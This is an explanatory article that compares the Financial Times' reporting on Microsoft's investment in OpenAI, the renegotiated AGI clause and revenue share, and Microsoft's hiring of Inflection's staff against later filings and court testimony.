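# Financial Times reporting on Microsoft's OpenAI partnership and the Inflection hiring deal

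## What Microsoft's investment bought, and how the FT reported it

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed $13bn by early 2023. In return, it received a share of OpenAI's earnings and a licence to its technology, and OpenAI became a very large customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI start-up, and licensed its technology without buying the company. Microsoft kept the details of its OpenAI agreement confidential, so for years outsiders learned the terms mainly from journalists, including some at the Financial Times (FT), who quoted unnamed sources. Company filings, regulators' reports and a 2026 trial have since made many of the terms public, so readers can now check the FT's reporting against them.

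### The capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The FT quoted this definition in *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), which The Irish Times reprinted.

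By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Each investor negotiated the cap in advance, and any return above it belonged to the non-profit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds.

The non-profit's board controlled this new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed papers accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their stake as a result. OpenAI told them to regard the money "in the spirit of a donation", according to an FT article of May 2025 that The Irish Times reprinted.

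Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and so not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected the main financial return to come from Azure. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, found her email among the exhibits in the lawsuit Musk brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

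### From $1bn to $13bn

The 2019 deal was for $1bn, with an option on a second billion. In March 2021 the companies agreed on up to $2bn more. They did not disclose that agreement until January 2023, when they announced a further "multibillion-dollar" investment without giving the figure. Bass (2023), in *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*, put the new investment at $10bn over several years, citing a person familiar with the discussions. Microsoft confirmed the $13bn total only in October 2024, in a quarterly filing that GeekWire reported. The filing left out another $750m that Microsoft reportedly invested the same month, and adding it is one way to arrive at the common phrase "more than $13bn".

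Microsoft had paid only $11.6bn of its commitment by September 2025, according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, and $11.9bn by the end of its 2026 financial year, the Polish site CentrumXP reported. The FT correctly distinguished between commitment and payment in November 2023, when it reported, citing one person, that Microsoft would not pay some of the money until OpenAI met future commitments. Its May 2025 article was less precise and described "more than $13bn" as already invested, which was too high even with the extra $750m added.

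Much of the funding came as cloud computing credit rather than cash that OpenAI could spend freely. Two of Bass's sources told her that much of the 2023 deal's value would come as Azure computing power. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported for Semafor that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the money, and that a significant portion consisted of cloud purchases, released in tranches. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied several such partnerships under its power to demand internal documents. Its summary listed commitments requiring AI developers to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud. None of these sources gives an exact split between cash and credit for OpenAI.

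Under the arrangement, money that Microsoft invested in OpenAI came back to it as sales. Om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) compares this to telecom equipment makers in the 1990s lending customers the money to buy their products. In the 2026 financial year, Microsoft took in $24.1bn from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, about twice what it had paid into the company since 2019. But Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would pass $100bn by June 2026, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

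### What each side gave and received

**A capped share of profits.** Bass reported in January 2023 that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment up to a fixed limit. The FT later gave the share as up to 49% but did not give the limit. Fortune had reported a limit of $92bn that January, and an FTC staff report repeated the figure two years later. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which emerged at the 2026 trial, gave the same figure. The limit was about seven times the $13bn investment, far below the 100 times that OpenAI's first investors could earn.

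The cap could also rise, which made it a weaker restraint. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that the target grew with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four 20% increases, before inflation, would take $92bn to about $191bn. David Schizer, a former law school dean who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI had to earn $275bn to pay every party its initial target, and that the non-profit would get about 2% of that sum. The non-profit was also due whatever remained afterwards, but each annual increase reduced that remainder. Nadella answered that the return could just as well have been zero, and that nobody else had been willing to take the risk.

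**A revenue share** is a fixed percentage of one company's sales paid to another, whether or not there is a profit. The FT put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales at 20% in April 2026. It also reported that Microsoft had been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling access to ChatGPT on its own servers. For a company losing as much as OpenAI, a claim on sales is worth far more in the short run than a claim on profits. Windows Central inferred from Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI might have lost $11.5bn in the third quarter of 2025, in which case a 49% share of profits would have paid Microsoft nothing. According to leaked figures published by The Decoder, Microsoft's revenue share for that quarter was $411m, which at 20% implies OpenAI sales of at least $2bn.

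Microsoft's investment bought a licence to use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property in its own products, such as the Copilot assistants. In 2023 the FT described the licence as exclusive and said it did not know how long the exclusivity would last. By May 2025 it had learned that the contract ran to 2030. The licence left out AGI, and only OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. One of Musk's lawyers suggested in court that the 2023 terms did include AGI, but Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that its exclusive rights would "continue until AGI or through 2030", a limit much like the one the FT had reported.

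OpenAI agreed to run its systems only on Azure. It gave up the ability to make cloud companies compete for its business, as it had when it moved from Amazon to Microsoft in 2016 and then took a large project to Google. In return, it got computing on a scale it could not have paid for. Within six months of the 2019 deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer almost as much as it wanted the technology. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had warned the board that Google was ahead, and he argued that Azure needed a demanding AI customer to show Microsoft what to build.

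Court files later revealed another term that the FT's early articles did not mention. The 2019 partnership agreement required "Major Decisions", such as a merger, dissolution or change of structure, to be approved by investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so no such decision could pass without its approval. Wetter testified that Microsoft's share had at one point reached 98%, and that the company had never refused a request.

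### "Minority owner" and "minority economic interest"

In December 2023, days after the UK competition authority said it was looking into the partnership, OpenAI changed a diagram on its website that had described Microsoft as a "minority owner". The new version said Microsoft had a "minority economic interest". The FT reported the change in *How Microsoft's multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*, and noted that OpenAI had left the page's last-updated date in June. OpenAI confirmed the edit and said the underlying agreement was the same. Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner* also described the change.

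According to the FT's sources, neither Microsoft nor the other investors owned conventional shares in OpenAI. Microsoft had a right to up to 49% of the profits of one subsidiary, which sat beneath a holding company that was itself beneath the charity. This was the article's larger point, because many reports had said that Microsoft could end up owning 49% of OpenAI. Bass had described a capped right to returns eleven months earlier, and the FT added the percentage, the position of the subsidiary and the change of wording.

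Shares normally carry votes, and an owner with enough votes can replace the directors, whereas a right to profits carries no vote unless the contract adds one. Shares also last as long as the company does, and their value has no ceiling. A right to profits pays out only when there is a profit to distribute, and Microsoft's ended at the cap. Microsoft relied on this distinction that same month in a statement carried by the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft's answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023), saying that it "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was only entitled to profit distributions.

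That was a fair description of the legal form, but it was also convenient for a company facing questions about control. It was slightly at odds with Microsoft's own accounts, which recorded a share of OpenAI's losses. Two years later the companies dropped the arrangement, and Microsoft exchanged its profit rights for a stake of about 27% in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

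### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, weeks before the article, the non-profit's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat or vote on the board, so it had no part in the decision. Mira Murati, whom the board had picked as interim chief, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

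Microsoft could not overrule OpenAI's directors, so it made it easier for the staff to leave. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and his colleagues, and on Sunday night Nadella said publicly that he would hire them. He later estimated that hiring the whole team would have cost about $25bn. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified that the offer made the employees' threats to quit much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. On Tuesday Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask about candidates for a new board. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

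The FT's analysis that week, *How Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI became a threat*, cited an interview from earlier in the year in which Nadella spoke of a "mutual dependence". Microsoft's new products ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers and money to run them. The text messages are consistent with that description. The article also said Microsoft had "no direct say" in how OpenAI was run, which fits less well with the approval rights in the 2019 agreement. However, those rights covered mergers and restructurings, not who ran the company, and on that question Microsoft had influence but no vote. It later obtained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

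### Who told the FT, and why they might have

Most of the FT's details came from unnamed people described only by how close they were to the matter. The December 2023 article mostly cites "people familiar with" the deal, without indicating which side they were on. The May 2025 article is more specific about its sources, quoting a senior Microsoft employee, who accused OpenAI of arrogance, and a person close to OpenAI, who said the talks were tough but would succeed. In April 2026 the FT quoted someone "familiar with Microsoft's position" who said "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", and the "we" makes it fairly clear that this person spoke for Microsoft.

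Unnamed sources usually have something to gain. A Microsoft employee who complains during a negotiation puts pressure on the other side without harming the official relationship. Someone close to OpenAI had reason to sound confident in May 2025, because recent investors could ask for their money back if the restructuring failed. The person who talked of certainty was presenting a concession as a good trade. In a milder example, the December 2023 article quoted an unnamed person saying that investors "own an economic interest", almost exactly the phrase OpenAI had just put on its website. Despite these motives, later filings and testimony support much of what these people said about the terms. Their accounts of who was winning deserve more suspicion because no filing can confirm them.

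The FT has its own commercial ties to OpenAI. On 29 April 2024 it announced a licensing agreement, described in OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT can show summaries and quotations from FT articles with links, and OpenAI can use FT journalism to improve its models. Christy, Nair and Soni (2024) noted in *Microsoft-backed OpenAI and FT ink latest media tie-up* that the parties did not disclose what OpenAI pays. The FT is also an OpenAI customer and had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, for all its employees earlier that year.

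The December 2023 article came out four months before the agreement. The May 2025 and April 2026 articles came out after it, and neither mentions it in the version The Irish Times printed, though the FT's originals may have carried a note that the reprints left out. The Next Web's *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024) disclosed in its opening sentence that the FT owned The Next Web. There is no obvious sign that the agreement softened the FT's coverage. The 2025 article gives space to OpenAI's critics, and the 2026 article ends with a source complaining of "constant drama at OpenAI".

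## How the AGI clause and the revenue share were renegotiated

Microsoft's original licence excluded AGI, and the terms that would have ended Microsoft's access once OpenAI reached it became known as the AGI clause. The clause had no practical effect on Microsoft while AGI was a distant prospect. By late 2024 it had become an obstacle to OpenAI's fundraising, and within 17 months the two companies had rewritten it twice, along with the revenue share and the cloud terms.

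### How the clause worked

Microsoft would lose its rights if OpenAI built a system that met its charter's definition of AGI and OpenAI's board then declared AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost under the AGI clause. In December 2024 the FT reported that Microsoft would lose access to the AGI system itself. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which Willison quotes, spoke of licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft may have been able to keep the older models. Keeping them would have helped little if competitors, or OpenAI itself, were selling something much better.

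The charter's definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which work counts or how to measure it. The 2023 agreement added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison reproduces, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100bn. Microsoft's own limit was $92bn, so in effect it would lose the technology only when the technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. OpenAI was losing money and was nowhere near that point. But the test depended on the ability to earn the profits, and the two sides could easily have disagreed about a forecast.

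The argument for the clause was that a technology able to do most human work should not belong to a company that answers to shareholders. OpenAI could fund its research by licensing only its earlier systems, without selling AGI itself. Willison cites a 2023 hypothetical by the columnist Matt Levine that roughly describes this plan. In it, OpenAI's board pays investors their capped return, ends their involvement and goes back to running the company for humanity.

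The clause's trigger was weak because OpenAI's board would be judging a vague standard while OpenAI stood to gain from the result. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the basis of one high-performing model. Even unused, the power to declare AGI gave OpenAI leverage in every other negotiation. The clause was also an incomplete protection against commercial misuse, because it restricted Microsoft but left OpenAI free to sell AGI itself.

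### From the first talks to the October 2025 agreement

The FT reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was discussing removing the AGI clause to attract more investment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft*. OpenAI was therefore ready to give up its own safeguard. The FT was right about the direction of the talks, but they took far longer than its report might have suggested. Ten months later, the companies had weakened the clause without removing it.

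In May 2025 three people with direct knowledge of the talks told the FT that Microsoft was offering to give up part of its stake in the restructured company. In return, according to the article, which The Irish Times reprinted, it wanted access to technology developed after 2030, when its contract ended. Microsoft did get longer access in October. Neither company has disclosed what stake Microsoft would otherwise have received, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave up equity for this. Its holding fell from 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds to about 27% after them because new investors bought in, not because Microsoft made a concession to OpenAI.

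The following month the FT reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract if the two sides could not agree on issues such as the size of its stake (Varghese and Babu, *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports*). Two days earlier The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives were considering accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Each report publicised one side's alternative to a deal. Microsoft's alternative was fairly strong, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and some investors' money depended on the restructuring. But the old contract would have left Microsoft with the AGI clause and nothing guaranteed after 2030. The companies signed a deal four months later, which does not contradict the FT's report that Microsoft had been prepared to abandon the talks.

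OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of the new agreement on 28 October, and Microsoft announced further changes on 27 April 2026. The table compares both with the earlier arrangement.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Payments no longer depend on AGI |
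| Licence to models and products | To 2030, without AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Cloud | Microsoft had first refusal on OpenAI's computing | APIs on Azure until AGI, other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Under a contract to 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
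| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped share of profits | Stake of about 27% | Stake of about 25% by June |

The most important change for Microsoft in October was that it would no longer lose access to OpenAI's models if AGI was declared. Other terms still depended on AGI, including the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would end when a panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel made a premature declaration much harder, though the companies did not announce who would sit on it or what evidence it would need.

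Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which suited Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief and a co-founder of Inflection, who planned for Microsoft to build its own models. Any models it built this way with OpenAI's technology before anyone declared AGI would be subject to limits on computing power, but the companies set those limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250bn of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had traded away a cloud exclusivity it "was struggling to meet anyway" for long-term access to the technology.

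### The Amazon dispute

Microsoft had kept one part of that exclusivity under the October terms. OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets outside companies' software send requests to its models, would stay on Azure until AGI.

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50bn in OpenAI, with $15bn up front and the rest subject to conditions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also became the exclusive outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running AI agents. BTW Media points out that the $50bn was the investment, not the price of a cloud contract. Headlines about a "$50 billion cloud deal" confused the two.

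In a joint statement that same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said their agreements had "always contemplated" partnerships like this one (OpenAI, 2026). The companies added that OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure, and that Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, even for requests arising from the work with Amazon. A stateless API handles each request separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. An agent on a long task needs that memory, so OpenAI and Amazon could argue that a service storing it on AWS was outside Microsoft's rights. Microsoft could reply that the agent still has to call the model at every step, and that those calls belong on Azure. This is an inference from the joint statement, but it would explain how all three companies could sign compatible announcements and still disagree about what they had agreed.

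Less than three weeks later, the FT reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both OpenAI and Amazon, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* describes the complaint less firmly, saying the Amazon deal potentially violates the "spirit, if not the letter" of the contract. That would be an awkward basis for a lawsuit, which gave Microsoft a good reason to make the threat through a newspaper.

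Microsoft does not appear to have sued. BTW Media found no public court filing or ruling. Less than six weeks after the FT's report, the companies changed the disputed term so that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. No document confirms that Microsoft seriously considered going to court, but the quick amendment suggests that the disagreement was real and that the friendly February statement had hidden it.

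### The April 2026 agreement in the FT and in the companies' words

The FT's article on the April agreement, reprinted by The Irish Times, correctly describes the basic trade, in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and received more certain payments. Some of the article's details differ from the text that Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) both published.

The FT reported that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models "after 2032", but the companies wrote that the licence runs "through 2032" and is non-exclusive now. The FT's wording implies that Microsoft would have exclusive rights until 2032 and some access for years afterwards, whereas under the terms the companies described, it lost exclusivity immediately and has no announced rights after 2032. The FT may have known of an unpublished extension, but it cited no source for one. A mistake in summarising the announcement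 seems more likely, so the companies' wording is the safer guide.

The article also reported that the companies had "scrapped" the AGI clause. Their announcement does not mention AGI, but it says OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and The Verge both took to mean that the clause was dead. Strictly, the phrase covers only the revenue share. However, the licence already included models made after AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights, which would have lasted until AGI, had now ended. The remaining issue was access to research methods, which the announcement did not address. OpenAI told the FT that it had begun a "wind-down process" to stop transferring frontier research, except what Microsoft needed for commercial use. "Scrapped" therefore looks like a fair description, although Microsoft seems to have given up some research access as part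 of the bargain.

The FT was less reliable on the value of Microsoft's holding. It described a stake of $135bn in a company valued at $852bn, which would be about 16%. The $135bn figure dated from October, when OpenAI was worth much less. Microsoft reported a 25% stake as of the end of June, which would have been worth about $213bn at the April valuation of $852bn.

Neither company disclosed the size of the revenue-share cap. One person familiar with the matter told the FT that it was likely to be annual, but the announcement refers to a "total cap". Two weeks later, The Information reported that total payments were limited to $38bn, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (Palyekar, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report, but a limit on total payments fits the companies' wording better than an annual cap.

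### What 20% of OpenAI's sales comes to

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10bn, an unnamed person said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the figure to what OpenAI told investors. At the 20% reported by the FT, Microsoft's share would be:

$10bn × 0.20 = $2bn

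Yet *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that the company booked $10bn of revenue from OpenAI in the same three months, about 11% of its total. The two figures match by coincidence. OpenAI's $10bn came from its customers, while Microsoft's came from OpenAI, whatever OpenAI used to pay it.

The other $8bn or so is probably mostly OpenAI's computing bill. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* explains that OpenAI pays Microsoft for cloud computing and the cost of building models, on top of the revenue share. The $24.1bn Microsoft reported for the year to June 2026 also included the revenue share, and its annual report does not separate the two. The $2bn is only an estimate, because the contract may count OpenAI's sales differently from the figure OpenAI gives investors. OpenAI had not necessarily paid for everything Microsoft recorded,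 and it owed Microsoft $6.0bn at the end of June.

Investors disagree about how to value this income. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told reporters that he would view it more favourably if it came from services that Microsoft sells to OpenAI. The writer Ed Zitron sees those services as the problem because Microsoft has built expensive data centres for a customer that might not be able to keep paying. Microsoft does not publish the split on which both views depend.

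The cap matters more as OpenAI's sales grow. Suppose the cap is $38bn, as The Information reported, and the count began in July 2026. If sales stayed at $10bn a quarter, Microsoft's 20% share would total $36bn by the end of 2030, just under the cap. If sales doubled to $20bn a quarter, Microsoft would receive $4bn a quarter and reach the cap in less than two and a half years. It would then receive nothing from further sales. Payments made before July might also count towards the cap, in which case Microsoft would reach it sooner.

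Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* estimates that the cap could save OpenAI $97bn through 2030. Uncapped payments would therefore total $135bn, which at a 20% share implies OpenAI sales of $675bn. That is an ambitious forecast, and the saving shrinks quickly if OpenAI misses it. An annual cap, which the FT's source described, would instead limit payments in the best years but continue some payments until 2030.

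### Whether investors gained at the mission's expense

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the restructuring, told the FT in May 2025 that the plan would reallocate "extraordinary wealth and power" from the public to OpenAI's investors. Several non-profit groups lobbied the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it.

OpenAI replied that its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would still control the business and own a large part of it. It also promised $25bn for health, curing diseases and helping society cope with disruption from AI, Nolan reported. A person close to the company had told the FT that raising $40bn under the old profit caps was "not achievable". The Delaware attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the plan in court after securing commitments on charitable assets and safety.

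These are reasonable answers to the complaint about money, since a charity with a large stake in a well-funded company may do better than one entitled to whatever is left over at a company that cannot raise capital. They do not really answer the complaint about power. OpenAI promised in 2019 to license only its pre-AGI technology, but Microsoft can now use post-AGI technology through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The underlying problem, as Columbia law professor Dorothy Lund described it to the FT, is that a mission-driven company that needs investors' money has to keep those investors happy.

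Musk took the same complaint to court. He accused Microsoft of "aiding and abetting" a breach of charitable trust, a claim that could succeed only if he proved that OpenAI had committed the breach. The trial opened on the day the companies announced their April agreement, and the FT warned that a defeat would put the partnership at risk. Two months later, Microsoft's annual accounts still recorded its stake in OpenAI and their commercial agreements.

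## How Microsoft hired Inflection's team without buying the company

In March 2024, with six years left on its licence from OpenAI, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an OpenAI competitor. Inflection had about 70 employees, a chatbot called Pi and a valuation of $4bn. Microsoft bought no shares but paid Inflection about $650m, nearly all of it for a licence to technology that Microsoft may not have needed.

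### Inflection and its investors

Reid Hoffman, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in 2022. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google now owns, and Simonyan was a well-known researcher who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. According to Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, they first planned to build an AI "chief of staff" that could manage a person's work and private life. But in May 2023 Inflection instead released Pi, a chatbot trained to be a sympathetic listener. By March 2024 Pi had more than a million daily users, far fewer than ChatGPT.

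Inflection raised $225m in its first major funding round, from the venture capital firm Greylock, the hedge fund Dragoneer and others. In June 2023 it raised another $1.3bn. Microsoft invested in both rounds, though most of the money came from other backers, including Nvidia, Bill Gates, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Hoffman. In the Reuters article *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, Hu and Varghese reported that part of the 2023 round was cloud credit.

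Hoffman had an interest on both sides of the deal. He had sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, after selling it LinkedIn, and he was also a director of Inflection and a partner at Greylock. NLPC's *Does Reid Hoffman Have an Undisclosed Conflict of Interest* quotes Microsoft's filings, according to which Greylock and another Hoffman-linked investment vehicle each held under 10% of Inflection, and Hoffman took no part in the board's review of the deal. NLPC, an activist group, has campaigned against Hoffman's re-election, but it quoted this disclosure approvingly. Despite his recusal, Greylock was among the investors who did best out of the payment. In June 2026 Hoffman announced that he would leave Microsoft's board later in the year to concentrate on a drug-discovery start-up, according to Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026).

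### What Microsoft paid for, and who reported it

Bloomberg broke the story on 19 March 2024. In *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*, Bass (2024) reported that Microsoft had put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business and hired most of his staff. The FT also covered the appointment, and its journalist Camilla Hodgson analysed Nadella's ties to AI start-ups.

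The Information, not the FT, first reported the payment figures. Two days after the announcement, it cited a person involved in the transaction as saying that Microsoft had agreed to pay about $650m. Bloomberg, in an article SCMP reprinted as *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, and Reuters each found a source for the same total and credited The Information with reporting it first. The three outlets may have had the same source, so their reports were not necessarily independent. The following week, Microsoft and Inflection confirmed the main amounts to Fast Company for its article *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*.

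Microsoft paid $620m for a non-exclusive licence to sell access to Inflection's models through Azure for several years, so Inflection could still sell them elsewhere. Microsoft paid another $33m, which earlier reports had rounded to $30m, for a waiver of any claims Inflection might have had over the hiring. It also renegotiated a $140m credit line that it had given Inflection partly to pay for Microsoft's services. Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee* quotes The Information on the credit line and the reason for the licence. According to a Microsoft source, one purpose of the licence was to protect Microsoft from lawsuits by Inflection's investors if Inflection's former staff did similar work at Microsoft, even if Microsoft never used the software.

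Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, but gave up its consumer ambitions and turned to building custom models for businesses. It had far more computing capacity than a small company needed. Bloomberg's sources said the company was trying to resell some of that capacity and wanted a partial refund from its cloud supplier, CoreWeave.

### Whether the figures add up

The confirmed $653m, which did not include pay, comes to about $9.3m for each of the 70 employees. Microsoft hired only "most" of them, so the figure per hire was higher, and with 60 hires it would have been nearly $11m. A source with direct knowledge told Fast Company that the whole deal, including salaries and stock, was probably worth more than $1bn, or over $14m per employee. But the only payment explicitly for the hiring was the $33m waiver, or less than $500,000 per employee. The price of the team therefore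 depends on how much of the licence fee one regards as payment for software.

Against the $1.525bn that Inflection had raised in its two rounds, $653m is about 43%. Even so, The Information reported that first-round investors would receive 1.5 times their money and second-round investors 1.1 times. If every investor had received that in cash, the bill would have been:

| Round | Raised | Return | Total payout |
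|---|---|---|---|
| First | $225m | 1.5 times | $337.5m |
| 2023 | $1.3bn | 1.1 times | $1.43bn |
| Both | $1.525bn | | $1.77bn |

Microsoft's payment covers the first round with more than $300m to spare, but falls about $1.1bn short of covering both rounds. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Inflection would also use cash it already had. For that cash to fill the gap, Inflection could have spent no more than about $410m since its founding, while training large models and paying for computing. That is hard to believe, particularly as some of the $1.3bn had never been cash.

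An internal Inflection document seen by Fast Company points to a simpler answer. The company expected to pay out $380m, enough to repay first-round investors 1.5 times their money and leave only about $42m for anyone else. That fits Reuters' report, which named Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors" as the recipients of the 1.5 times return. Most likely, the $380m went mainly to first-round investors, and Inflection settled with large second-round backers in some other way, perhaps by returning unspent money or cancelling unused credit. This is a guess, because nobody has published the payments to each investor.

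The sources also disagree about what investors gave up. Fast Company described the payout as buying back their equity, while DeepLearning.AI said they kept it. On the day of the deal, Hoffman said he anticipated "good future upside", which makes more sense if investors kept at least some of their shares.

Siegler suggests another way to value the deal, based on Inflection's chips. Suleyman had said that the company had about 22,000 Nvidia H100s, which at roughly $30,000 each would be worth $660m, almost exactly what Microsoft paid. The match is probably a coincidence, because Microsoft did not get the chips, and Inflection's request for a refund from CoreWeave suggests that it was renting at least some of them.

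The companies have not said how many employees moved, how long the licence lasts or how much cash Inflection had left, and they declined to disclose what Microsoft pays Suleyman and Simonyan. A Microsoft source told Fast Company that Suleyman's package includes stock that vests over ten years, and that its size partly reflected his equity in Inflection. If so, part of his pay compensated him for his shares, as an acquisition might have.

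### A takeover in all but name, or hiring with a licence

Microsoft presented the deal as recruitment. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) told employees that it was an "organizational update" and that "several members of the Inflection team" had chosen to join. He did not mention the payment. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) described a "renewed emphasis" on selling its technology to developers, which the start-up said it had long planned. The company promised that Pi would not change immediately and said its models would also be available on other companies' clouds.

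This account has some merit. Employees are free to change jobs, and Microsoft did not obtain Inflection's shares, its customers, or exclusive use of its models. Inflection could in principle have hired new researchers and competed again.

Robison's article treats the deal as an attempt to get the benefits of an acquisition while avoiding regulators, who would have challenged one. It notes that Microsoft had nearly done the same thing four months earlier, when it offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff after the board fired Altman. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, told Reuters that Inflection would become "a shell of its former self" and that the deal could be seen as an effort to reduce competition.

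The payments are easier to explain as part of a takeover. Employers do not normally fund the repayment of investors in a recruit's old company, or pay that company $33m not to sue. The licence, which Microsoft wanted partly as protection from those investors, would also be an odd purchase on its own. Microsoft hired most of the company, including two of its three founders, so "several members" was a considerable understatement. But it did not take over the whole business, and the rest kept trading. The deal could fairly be called the purchase of a team, with enough money attached to satisfy Inflection's investors. It was up to competition authorities to decide whether that legally counted as a merger.

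### Suleyman's job at Microsoft

Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Nadella gave Suleyman the existing teams behind Copilot, Bing and the Edge browser. Suleyman later recruited more researchers from DeepMind, and Fortune (2025) cites the FT's report that someone close to those hires considered them critical to his plan to put AI agents into Copilot.

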